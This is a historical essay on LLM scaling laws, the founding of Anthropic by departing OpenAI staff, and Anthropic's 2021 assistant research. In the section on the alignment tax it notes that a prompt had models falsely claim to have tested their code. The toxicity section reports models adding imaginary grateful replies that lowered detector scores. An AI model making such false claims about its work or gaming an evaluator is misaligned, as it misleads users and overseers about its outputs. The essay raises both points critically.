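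"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gave two main reasons why its results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues. The first was the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually so that it is small by the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and read off the loss at points along the way. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was meant to end there, so short training looked less effective than it was. This made large models look worse at small computing budgets, where they could train on only a little data, but not at large ones, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with the budget than it did. The second reason was that most of the 2020 models were very small, many with fewer than 100 million weights, and the trend curves slightly at larger sizes.

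Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their recipe by training one large model, Chinchilla. It had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same amount of computing. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects it scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Because it was smaller, it also took less computing to run. By their estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on more than 4.2 trillion tokens, fourteen times as many as GPT-3 was. Their figures also imply that the computing used to train GPT-3 would have produced a better model with about 50 billion weights and a trillion tokens.

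*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) had only two comparable runs at full scale, and warned that its rule might still recommend models that were too large. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the 2022 paper's data and challenged its confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455.

The correction appeared in March 2022, after Anthropic had trained its first series of models, so the founding group had left OpenAI with a recipe that wasted computing. Hoffmann and colleagues found the mistake using the same method as Kaplan and colleagues. They trained a series of small models, fitted a trend, extended it and checked it with a large run. DeepMind had adopted this method by then, perhaps with help from Geoffrey Irving as well as from papers. Hao reports that Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, circulated a memo arguing for larger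 language models.

By 2025 and 2026, developers were using the equal-growth rule as a reference point and often departing from it on purpose. The rule finds the best model for a training budget, but a company also pays each time someone uses the model, and smaller models cost less to run. Developers therefore train small models on more tokens than the rule prescribes, as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the 2020 exponents as the reasoning that led to models as large as GPT-3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any scaling law as a local description of the data, with a slope that can vary between settings, rather than as a universal theorem. Leading companies have mostly stopped publishing the sizes and token counts of their best models, so outsiders cannot easily tell which ratios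 they use.

### The dispute over scaling as safety work

The founders have argued that a laboratory must predict what its models will be able to do in order to make them safe. If it can predict that the next model will be much better, it has time to prepare tests and safeguards. Otherwise it learns about a dangerous ability only after building a model that has it.

They also needed good language models for their safety experiments. In 2019 Amodei told Hao that he wanted one strong enough that "we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". The results on Reddit summaries support him to some extent, since larger language models made better preference models.

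Other arguments concerned timing. According to Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its language model as fast as possible but delay its release, to gain a lead over less careful rivals. Some at OpenAI also worried about a "hardware overhang". If researchers held back while chips improved, somebody could later scale up very suddenly, leaving everyone else less time to adapt. Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on human preferences, later wrote that he thought this effect was real, and he guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed.

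Critics, including some who share the founders' worries about AI, think the work mainly sped up a race. In their view, every competitor could learn from the papers what to do, and GPT-3 showed that it worked. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, proposed pooling the company's computing to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until OpenAI released ChatGPT. The critics take this delay as evidence that nobody else was about to do what OpenAI did. One guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

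Critics also object that a plan to build early and release late works only if the people who make the plan control the release. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to outside customers in June 2020, within weeks of publishing the paper. They answer the overhang argument by saying that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more, and that any company in a race could use the same excuse.

People disagree about whether OpenAI's scaling work sped up other companies, and the answer depends on what those companies would have done without it. Hestness and others had found scaling trends in 2017, and several companies built models of GPT-3's size within about two years of it. This suggests that many groups could have built such a model. But these companies built theirs after GPT-3 and copied the number of tokens it was trained on, so their models are also evidence of its influence. It seems likely that OpenAI's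 work sped them up, though the evidence does not show by how much.

The argument from foresight is sound but limited, because the formulas predict loss, while people worry about abilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the smooth fall in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability, comparing it to the smooth growth of an economy, which gives no indication of the particular inventions behind it. Researchers have to train and test a series of models to learn how abilities depend on loss, as Brown and colleagues did with their eight. This is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to publish the recipe and no reason to sell the largest model soon after training it. Hao reports that Amodei and others had come to believe that they had never had a real say in the decision to sell it.

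## Who left OpenAI, who stayed, and why, December 2020 to May 2021

OpenAI's employees learned at a staff meeting in December 2020 that Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, was leaving. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure publicly on 29 December in an *Organizational update*. The company wrote that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wished Amodei and his co-founders well and looked forward to working with them. Amodei told his colleagues that they all had the same goal.

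In the same post, OpenAI promoted Mira Murati to senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. She had led the launch of its API, the paid service through which outside customers used GPT-3. OpenAI promoted her because it wanted to bring research, product and safety work closer together, whereas one group was leaving to do less product work.

### From the announcement to the first funding

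The others left over about two months. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and Chris Olah, who led its interpretability research, announced their departures on Twitter. Contributors to an online forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, identified many of the rest from reports and LinkedIn profiles. They named Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann, as well as Daniela Amodei, who left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. One contributor later estimated that 90% of the people discussed in the thread were working for Anthropic. Jacob Jackson was an exception, because he left to work on his own project.

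Accounts of when the company began differ by a few weeks. The New Indian Express puts the launch four weeks after the December resignations. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) gives January 2021, and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) gives February. When Anthropic announced its second funding round, it wrote only that it dated from "the beginning of 2021". A difference of a month matters little for lags of a year or more.

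On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The New Indian Express reports that Schmidt invested tens of millions of dollars, and that Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the "effective altruists" who supplied the early money. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to make charitable giving as efficient as possible, and some of its members were among the first to take the dangers of AI seriously. These investors had reasons to care about safety research as well as profit, which probably made it easier for a company without a product to raise money.

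The sum was large for a new company but only an eighth of the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019.

Anthropic planned to spend the money on computing-intensive research aimed at large systems that people could steer and interpret. It also wanted to build human feedback more closely into the way developers train and release such systems. Amodei said he expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term" and to deploy systems later. The company listed its team's earlier work, which included GPT-3, scaling laws, learning from human preferences, two lines of interpretability research and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Anthropic was looking for recruits and investors, so it had good reason to present this list generously. For some of the projects, most of the people who did the work had not joined the company.

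Reports vary on how many OpenAI people had joined by then. AI Business, in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, counted at least nine besides the two Amodeis. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) counted around 12 others. Thirteen names are public: the seven co-founders; Askell, Henighan, Joseph and Mann; and two other researchers, Danny Hernandez and Kamal Ndousse.

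### The seven co-founders and what they could do

Anthropic counts seven co-founders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. The cover refers to Dario and Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders". Through a jointly owned company, the seven will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although an independent trust will elect most of the directors. Press profiles of the offering name the other five as Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. Mann is not among the seven, although Wikipedia's article on Anthropic lists him as a founder and people often describe him as one.

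Dario Amodei worked on both safety and large language models at OpenAI, but Anthropic's admirers and critics each tend to mention only one of these. According to his LinkedIn profile, he led the safety team from 2016 to 2018, was then research director and later vice president of research until the end of 2020, and "led the effort to build GPT2 and 3". A contributor to *Anthropic’s founding team consists of, specifically, people who formerly led safety*, an online discussion of how to describe the founders, cited the profile and thought it misleading to call him only a former head of safety. He brought to Anthropic first-hand experience of preference training and of choosing and running a very large project.

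Brown had the most experience building one. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* reports that he was among OpenAI's first 20 employees, left for Google and came back in 2018 to lead research engineering. According to Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, he then led the training of GPT-3. He had the engineering knowledge that the GPT-3 paper only outlines.

Jared Kaplan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University since 2012, worked for OpenAI as a research consultant and was never on its staff, so he had no job there to resign from when he joined Anthropic. Expansión, a Mexican business magazine, reports that his consulting included work on GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. McCandlish, also a physicist by training, joined OpenAI as a safety researcher and, Globes reports, worked on the early development of Codex. Both brought scaling-law practice to Anthropic.

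Olah came to OpenAI in 2018 after three years at Google Brain, and he built and led its interpretability team.

The other two co-founders, Clark and Daniela Amodei, had skills that rarely appear in technical papers. Clark was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI in 2016, where he worked first in strategy and communications and later as policy director. He knew how governments and the press reacted to new models, and he was one of GPT-3's authors. Amodei joined in 2018 as an engineering manager and head of personnel, so she had the experience a new laboratory needs in hiring researchers and settling their disputes. She also helped lead the project that produced OpenAI's early language models, and she later became vice president of safety and policy.

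These people had long histories together. Globes reports that Daniela Amodei has known Kaplan and Olah for 15 years, that Brown and McCandlish once shared a flat, and that Kaplan and McCandlish worked together at Stanford. The New Indian Express, citing the New York Times, adds that Kaplan and Olah had been the Amodeis' housemates and that Dario once tutored Olah in mathematics. Probably few of the security analyst teams that Groysberg studied knew each other as well. The siblings had also managed the work of the other five at OpenAI, so the new company started with managers whom the other five were used to.

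### Where the authors went

The author lists of five papers give a better idea of how much of OpenAI's expertise left with the co-founders than their biographies do. The papers are the three main ones on preference training, the first on scaling laws for language models, and the GPT-3 paper.

The count groups authors by employer at the end of 2021. Authors are counted at Anthropic if their names appear on either of the company's first two large research papers, published that December. They are counted at OpenAI if OpenAI credited them on work from 2022 or later and nothing suggests that they had already left. Everyone else goes in the last column.

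| Paper | Authors | At Anthropic | At OpenAI | Elsewhere or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017, preferences in games and robotics | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, preferences with GPT-2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020, preferences for summaries | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020, scaling laws | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Brown and colleagues, 2020, GPT-3 | 31 | 8 | 18 | 5 |

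"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had ten authors, and five of them, including the two who had led the work, were at Anthropic by the end of 2021. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", the paper on summarizing Reddit posts, had nine. Only Dario Amodei, who had a senior role on it, was at Anthropic by then, and five of the other eight were still at OpenAI. The founding group had therefore taken a large share of the people who knew how to plan big training runs, but few of those who had spent 2020 training labellers, checking their answers and retraining preference models.

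Most of the people who had run the labelling were still at OpenAI or had gone somewhere other than Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote all three preference papers, left early in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Daniel Ziegler went to Redwood Research, another non-profit. Geoffrey Irving was already at DeepMind. Jan Leike, the only author of the 2017 paper in the OpenAI column, was at DeepMind when he worked on it. He joined OpenAI in early 2021 to lead its alignment team, which worked on making models do what people intend.

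Jeffrey Wu and Alec Radford, who stayed at OpenAI, each worked on four of the five papers, the same number as Brown. OpenAI therefore still had researchers with first-hand experience of both preference training and large language models, so a lack of knowledge would not explain any slowness there in combining the two.

Author lists are a crude measure because they give equal weight to the person who designed an experiment and the person who maintained the cluster, and they leave out unpublished work. Askell is on none of the three preference papers, but OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions lists her as an author, with a note that she did the work at OpenAI and had since moved to Anthropic. She therefore brought more recent experience of that project than the table suggests. Olah and Daniela Amodei worked on none of the five papers, so they do not appear in the count. Three people's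 employer at the end of 2021 is also uncertain: Nisan Stiennon, who is listed on two of the preference papers, and two people listed on the GPT-3 paper. Moving them to the OpenAI column would sharpen the contrast between the methods.

### How much of OpenAI's safety work went with them

In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022), Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, tried to correct the belief that most of the company's alignment researchers had gone to Anthropic. He wrote that, apart from interpretability research, the main group doing alignment work at the end of 2020 was the Reflection team. All seven of its members had co-written the Reddit summary paper, and by August 2022 four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. Hilton acknowledged that most interpretability research at OpenAI had stopped after the split, and that although several of Olah's former team remained,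 most of them were working on something else.

Hilton wrote in his own name, but Altman and Murati reviewed a draft. His figures agree with the author lists, because the paper's other two authors, Radford and Dario Amodei, were not on the team. The figures are from twenty months after the split, so they do not show how many people left in the first weeks.

Readers accepted the count but objected to the impression it gave. Howie Lempel, who cautioned that he had almost no view inside OpenAI, replied with a list of departures compiled from public information such as LinkedIn profiles. He noted that the alignment team had lost its leader, Christiano, and that Dario and Daniela Amodei, two senior people who oversaw safety work without belonging to the team, had gone to Anthropic. So had the head of interpretability, the policy director, two others who had worked on policy, and Henighan, who had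 been on the safety staff in a different group. Lempel also named people with similar concerns whom OpenAI had since hired, including Leike, but warned that he had not searched for new hires as thoroughly as for departures.

Another reader, who was repeating what he had heard and said he might be wrong, argued that counting only the official alignment team would miss many people who left over safety. These people had joined OpenAI because they worried about AI, but worked as engineers or in other jobs that nobody called safety work. He said some of them followed Amodei, while others went to Redwood or started their own projects because they no longer expected to do useful safety research at OpenAI.

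Hilton added a note to his post that the figure was not meant as a complete picture. In a December 2023 review of the post, he wrote that his main regret was mentioning Anthropic at all, since he had only wanted to show that OpenAI still had the capacity to do alignment research. In March 2026 he added a harsher warning that OpenAI and its leaders tend to make misleading statements. He still roughly stood by his 2024 assessment of how accurate the post had been at the time.

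The two sides were mostly counting different people. Hilton counted specialists on one team, while his critics counted managers and anyone who cared about the problem. Specialists matter more for where know-how goes, and managers have more influence over which work gets priority. OpenAI kept most of its preference-training specialists but lost the executives who had overseen them. It also lost the leader of its interpretability research and then stopped most of that work, even though several people who could have continued it stayed.

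OpenAI could replace some of this by hiring. By Hilton's rough classification in August 2022, it had about 30 researchers working on alignment, 15 on policy, and 100 on making models more capable. A team of seven had grown into several groups, although the 2022 figure may include kinds of work that Hilton did not count in 2020.

### Why they left

Anthropic's founders have consistently named safety as their reason for leaving OpenAI. They told Vox, for *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. OpenAI declined to comment for that article. Globes reports that Daniela Amodei told an audience at Stanford in 2026 that the departure was a chance to build an organisation centred on safety and responsibility, as well as a move away from a company whose direction they disagreed with.

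The co-founders' individual accounts vary more. Dario Amodei said in a 2025 podcast that the organisations he had worked for did not focus enough on the kind of impact he wanted to have. Olah recalled in a video Anthropic published that he had long favoured a non-profit for safety research over a commercial company. The co-founders evidently had to debate among themselves whether to build and sell large models.

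The only explanation from the time of the departure is OpenAI's, which said in December 2020 that the group wanted to do more research and less product work. It was also the easiest explanation for both sides to agree on. OpenAI had just begun selling access to its best model and would not have wanted to announce that its head of research had doubts about how it handled safety. The people leaving had not yet raised any money and had little to gain from a public quarrel.

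The first press report of a rift came from the Financial Times in May 2021, on the day of the funding announcement. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes the article, which cited two people familiar with the split who said it followed differences over the company's direction after Microsoft's 2019 investment. This partly supports OpenAI's account, since the investment made commercial products more important. It also fits the founders' account, because a company with customers and a large investor has stronger reasons to release models quickly. Hao's report that Amodei and others felt they had no real say in the sale of GPT-3 is consistent with this.

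The Wall Street Journal published a more personal account in March 2026, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. The Journal, as republished by Mint, accepts that the founders left over safety but argues that power, credit and old grievances also played a part. Much of the account concerns Dario Amodei's relations with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

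One quarrel began in 2017, when Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, to list every employee's contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff, including a future co-founder of Anthropic, then lost their jobs, and Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. Later that year Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most things that people can) to governments. He had in mind the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason and considered resigning.

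After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei soon found out that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei considered the two promises incompatible.

The next dispute was over the language models. Brockman wanted to work on the project that Radford had started and was leading with Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, the research director, refused. When Altman asked Daniela Amodei to find a way to include Brockman, she offered to step down as a leader of the project, and Altman and Brockman eventually gave in. Dario Amodei also felt that others got credit for his work. He was annoyed when Brockman went on a podcast to discuss OpenAI's charter, because Amodei thought he himself had contributed more to it. The Decoder, in *Anthropic reportedly views itself as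 the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, adds from the same Journal report that Amodei resented missing a meeting with Barack Obama. It also notes that the Journal's reporter, Keach Hagey, found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation.

The people she interviewed were recalling events from up to ten years earlier, at a time when the two companies were competing for investors and in open conflict over military contracts. Each side had reason to make the other look petty or reckless. Most of the episodes told in detail date from 2016 to 2018, and Amodei stayed for at least two more years. These episodes help explain why he did not trust OpenAI's leaders, but not why he left in December 2020. The new developments by then were Microsoft's investment and the sale of GPT-3.

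The personal and safety explanations for the departures also overlap. Someone who believes that a powerful model is dangerous in careless hands will care a great deal about who controls its release. An argument over who runs the language-model project is then partly an argument about safety, and a broken promise about who is in charge is relevant to both explanations. It is therefore hard to say how much each reason mattered, and the founders may not know either.

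Some people who share the founders' fears about AI doubt that concern for safety set them apart from the colleagues they left. The essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* follows eight OpenAI colleagues who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, most of whom had worked directly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3. Its author concedes that they did not build these models alone, and that Sutskever officially directed the scaling work. The papers' author lists support the essay to some extent, since Anthropic drew its staff far more heavily from the scaling-law paper than from the latest preference paper. The founders regarded scaling as part of safety research, so this does not contradict their stated reason for leaving, but it does mean they took OpenAI's most commercially valuable skills with them.

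None of these accounts describes OpenAI forbidding anyone to train models on preferences, fit scaling laws or study the inside of a network. The arguments were about who decided what to do with the results. If the accounts are right, the founders left to control how much priority each method got, not because OpenAI had refused to use one. That control would matter most for work such as interpretability, which brought in no money.

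### Code, weights and data

Neither company has said much about what departing employees could take with them. OpenAI's announcement does not mention code, model weights or data, and neither does Anthropic's funding announcement five months later. Such assets ordinarily stay with the employer. But California, where both companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining or starting a competitor, so the founders were free to use what they knew at Anthropic.

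The few documented details are consistent with Anthropic having to build its own systems. OpenAI continued to sell access to GPT-3, so it kept the weights and the software that ran the model. Anthropic raised money for research that needed large amounts of computing and advertised for engineers.

Somebody could still have taken a copy, since copying files leaves the originals in place. But neither the press reports of 2021 nor the profiles of the founders published for the share offering mention OpenAI accusing anyone of this. That is fairly good evidence that nobody did, given how openly the two companies have attacked each other since. The evidence is weaker for smaller things, such as a useful script or a list of settings, because OpenAI might never have noticed the copying or might not have thought it worth a lawsuit.

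The terms on which the group left are not public. OpenAI's talk of collaboration could suggest that it let them keep using some internal tools or unpublished results for a while, but it might have made them sign strict confidentiality agreements. Anyone could download GPT-2's weights and the code and comparisons that OpenAI had released with its preference papers, but members of the founding group had also seen the internal versions and knew which parts had caused problems.

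They had also seen results that OpenAI never published, and could use what they remembered once they had written new training software and found enough processors to run it.

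## The first year at Anthropic, 2021

The founding group needed software and hardware for training models before it could use what it remembered from OpenAI. In a podcast interview transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, Tom Brown recalled that his two main projects in the first year were writing the software to train a large model and getting enough processors to run it. Seven people had started the company during the pandemic without knowing whether they would ever make a product. By Brown's account, about 25 people from OpenAI joined within a few months, and the group got going faster because they already knew how to work together.

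That is about twice the number whose names are public. Brown was speaking from memory years later, and he may have counted people whose jobs would not get them named in research papers. He also said the core of the group came from OpenAI's safety and scaling teams.

### Code, computers, data and raters

The largest model that Anthropic described that year had 52 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 104 gigabytes, while Nvidia's largest processor of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory than that, because the software also stores a gradient and running averages for every weight. The software has to split the model across processors and pass results between them at every step. A processor sits idle while it waits for results from another, so this software largely determines how long a training run takes and what it costs.

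Anthropic's staff wrote their own system instead of adopting an existing one, according to Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (2025), which summarises an interview with Nicholas Joseph. They also wrote tools to find where time was going in a run spread over many machines. They worked out how their cloud provider had arranged its data centre, since processors close together usually exchange data faster than distant ones. Joseph, who was in a good position to know but was describing his own achievement, credited this work with letting a small company compete with much larger ones.

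Joseph mentioned an estimate of $5 million for training GPT-3, which Anthropic could afford with its $124 million. Anthropic's largest model took about 40% as much computing as GPT-3, so it would have cost around $2 million at the same price. That estimate covers only one successful run, not salaries, failed runs or earlier experiments.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) lists what each contributor did. Brown led the work on training software with Sam McCandlish, and Joseph was central to the training system. Tom Henighan managed the cluster and studied the numerical stability of large runs, or whether small rounding errors grow until they spoil the training. Nova DasSarma helped with the cluster and later became lead systems architect, a job that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes as covering security as well as computing.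 Andy Jones was central to the software that generates a trained model's responses. Of these six, Brown, McCandlish, Joseph and Henighan came from OpenAI.

About 55% of the 400 billion training tokens came from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, after heavy filtering. Books from the internet made up 32% and Python code 10%. The rest included Wikipedia, patents, legal documents, film scripts and chat logs, mostly from The Pile, a collection that other researchers had released in 2020. The team removed near-duplicates using the method in the GPT-3 paper and used each document once. Ben Mann led the data collection with Danny Hernandez, who ran the research on data quality.

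Anthropic also needed its own labelling website. Amanda Askell drew the first version, and Mann built most of it. A person typed any request, saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic could use the same page to compare two models or collect choices for training a preference model. Askell also recruited and trained the workers who used it.

Anthropic soon shared some of what it had learned. In *Why and how of scaling large language models*, Joseph (2022) explained to users of PyTorch, a free software library for neural networks, how to train one model efficiently across many machines. Anthropic planned to use the $580 million from its second funding round to expand beyond its first year's equipment and build large-scale experimental infrastructure.

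### Who wrote the December 2021 paper

Askell and colleagues published their paper in December 2021, the same month Anthropic published its first study of the computations inside small language models. Their paper was the first to use the new training code, data, cluster and website together, so it is the best early evidence of what the founding group had brought from OpenAI.

At least 12 of its 22 authors had worked at OpenAI. Eight had co-written the GPT-3 paper: Askell, Brown, Henighan, Mann, McCandlish, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, who had been a consultant. Joseph had co-written OpenAI's paper on Codex, and Chris Olah had led interpretability research there. Hernandez was an early OpenAI researcher, according to Clearer Thinking (2023), a podcast that interviewed him. Kamal Ndousse is also publicly known to have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The other ten co-wrote neither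 paper, though some may have worked at OpenAI earlier or in other roles.

Kaplan conceived and led the project and ran some of the first preference-model experiments. Yuntao Bai and Anna Chen wrote the training code for the preference models and did most of the experiments with them. Neither is listed on any of OpenAI's three main papers on preference training, and only two of the 22 authors are. Amodei gave expertise and advice, and Brown led work on the training software.

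The people who did preference training at Anthropic had not done it at OpenAI, but those who did the large training runs had done much the same job before.

### Seven models trained on the same text

Askell and colleagues trained seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion weights, each roughly four times the size of the one before. They trained all seven on the same 400 billion tokens and kept the width at 128 times the number of layers, a ratio that Kaplan's team at OpenAI had found to be close to the best. They could then attribute differences between the models to size.

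By the paper's figures, the six smaller models together took only about a third as much computing as the largest. With all seven, the team could repeat every later experiment at each size and see a trend instead of a single result.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, smallest | 13 million | 400 billion | 31,000 |
| Anthropic | 42 million | 400 billion | 9,500 |
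| Anthropic | 197 million | 400 billion | 2,000 |
| Anthropic | 810 million | 400 billion | 490 |
| Anthropic | 2.7 billion | 400 billion | 150 |
| Anthropic | 13 billion | 400 billion | 31 |
| Anthropic, largest | 52 billion | 400 billion | 7.7 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The largest model was trained on about 7.7 tokens per weight (400 billion ÷ 52 billion). This was four and a half times GPT-3's ratio but well under half of Chinchilla's, which DeepMind published three months later. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same amount of computing would have trained a model of about 32 billion weights on about 650 billion tokens. Only the largest of the seven models fell below Chinchilla's ratio.

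Most of the increase in training tokens per weight came from building a smaller model, so it does not show that the founders had already noticed the mistake in OpenAI's 2020 recipe. Even with GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, a model with 52 billion weights would have had 5.8 tokens per weight.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

OpenAI had used preference training to teach a model one narrow task at a time, such as continuing a story cheerfully or summarising a Reddit post. Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that would take any request, so they needed a description of good behaviour that applied to every task. They called a system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words partly because they are easy to remember.

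A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it needs and suggests a better approach if the request is misguided. An honest assistant gives accurate information, and its claims should be right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. It should also be honest about what it can do, so it shouldn't offer to book a flight if it has no way to book one. A harmless assistant avoids being offensive, declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

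These qualities overlap and sometimes conflict. For example, helping someone build a bomb would harm others. The team considered honesty largely part of being helpful, but listed it separately because it deserves particular attention. They considered a fourth word, "handleable", for a system that accepts correction and follows instructions as people intended them. They also warned that methods for making a model follow human values work for any values, so someone could use them to build a tool for censorship or misinformation.

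To measure progress, the researchers wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse response. About 50 tested each of the three qualities, and the rest tested other behaviour. The models scored highest on honesty, which the team found "a bit ironic", since the same models made things up freely in conversation. The honesty questions mostly tested whether a model knew the right answer. They did not account for how much each model knew, even though a small model that admits ignorance is no less honest than a large one that answers correctly.

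### A prompt in place of training

Before trying methods that needed more resources, the team wanted to know how well a written prompt alone could make a model behave as an assistant. Catherine Olsson and Kaplan wrote 14 imaginary conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The software placed this text before whatever the user typed, and the model continued in the same manner. Olsson and Kaplan wrote the prompt quickly, before the test questions existed, so they could not have fitted it to the tests.

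The models did better on the 200 questions with the prompt, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. None of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the large models often avoided harmful behaviour. They had apparently learned the assistant's character and applied it to situations that the prompt did not cover.

Deep Ganguli's experiments on toxic language gave the clearest trend with size. Each model continued 1,000 sentence openings 25 times each, and an automatic detector scored the results. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt and less with it, and the prompt made the most difference when the opening was itself toxic. Automatic detectors are unreliable, especially on text about some minorities. The prompted models also tended to add an imaginary reply from a grateful user, which lowered the toxicity score by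 more than the prompt did, so the researchers had to stop the models from writing these replies.

The prompt took up more than three quarters of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at once, so the team looked for a way to put the prompt's effect into the weights, which they called context distillation. Training the model on the 14 conversations does not do this. The team's example was a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has just read the list predicts 64 next, but a model trained on the list learns that such lists begin with 1, and does not start its output with 64 however long it trains.

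Context distillation trains a new model to predict, without the prompt, what the original model would predict with it. The loss is

L = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, and D is the KL divergence that OpenAI had used to keep preference-trained models close to their starting point. For a single token,

D = sum over all tokens x of p₀(x | C) × ln( p₀(x | C) / p(x) )

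Suppose only two tokens are possible. The original model, given the prompt, assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the new model, without the prompt, assigns them 20% and 80%. Then D is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38. Training moves the new model's probabilities towards 60% and 40%, which lowers D towards zero. OpenAI had used the same kind of measure as a penalty, to limit how much training changed a model, rather than to move the model towards a target.

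The team ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary text and questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites. At each position, they saved the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens and combined the rest into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities without the prompt. On many of their tests, the trained models did about as well as models given the full prompt, though people comparing the two preferred the full prompt about 53% of the time.

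### The alignment tax

Developers may be reluctant to make a model safer if that makes it worse at its tasks. Researchers call this loss in performance the alignment tax. When developers use a prompt to make a model safer, they can easily measure the tax by running the same tests with and without the prompt.

On two sets of Python programming problems, the small models did noticeably worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better with it. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size. Changing the spacing and punctuation of the passages affected scores much more than the prompt did.

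Part of the improvement in programming may have come from the way the team framed the problems rather than from the 14 conversations in the prompt. When the team added the prompt, they also presented each problem as a conversation in which the assistant introduces its code with the words "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct". A sentence like that may lead a model to write the sort of code that usually follows it. No model had tested anything, so the sentence also fits poorly with the team's definition of honesty.

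The experiment tested only the mildest method available, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that stronger ones might reduce performance more. But they had turned a general worry about this loss into something that could be measured across model sizes, and the first measurements showed almost no loss for large models.

### What 6,000 comparisons showed

The team then asked people which model they preferred. For each conversation, the website chose two models, showed their responses in random order and slowed the faster model so that people couldn't recognise either by its speed. Contractors made about 6,000 comparisons.

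The researchers turned these comparisons into Elo scores by fitting them with the same formula that trains a preference model. A lead of 100 points means that people choose the stronger model 64% of the time. The score rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion weights, then almost stopped rising. People preferred the 13-billion-weight model to the 2.7-billion one 66% of the time, and they preferred the 52-billion one to the 2.7-billion one no more often. When they compared the two largest models directly, they chose the larger 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 points.

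Askell and colleagues did not think the two models were equally good. They blamed the contractors, who worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, had only simple instructions and had an incentive to finish quickly. This explanation is plausible, because the largest model did better on other measures, but it is also convenient. The experiment cannot rule out that, with a prompt alone, models larger than 13 billion weights perform little better.

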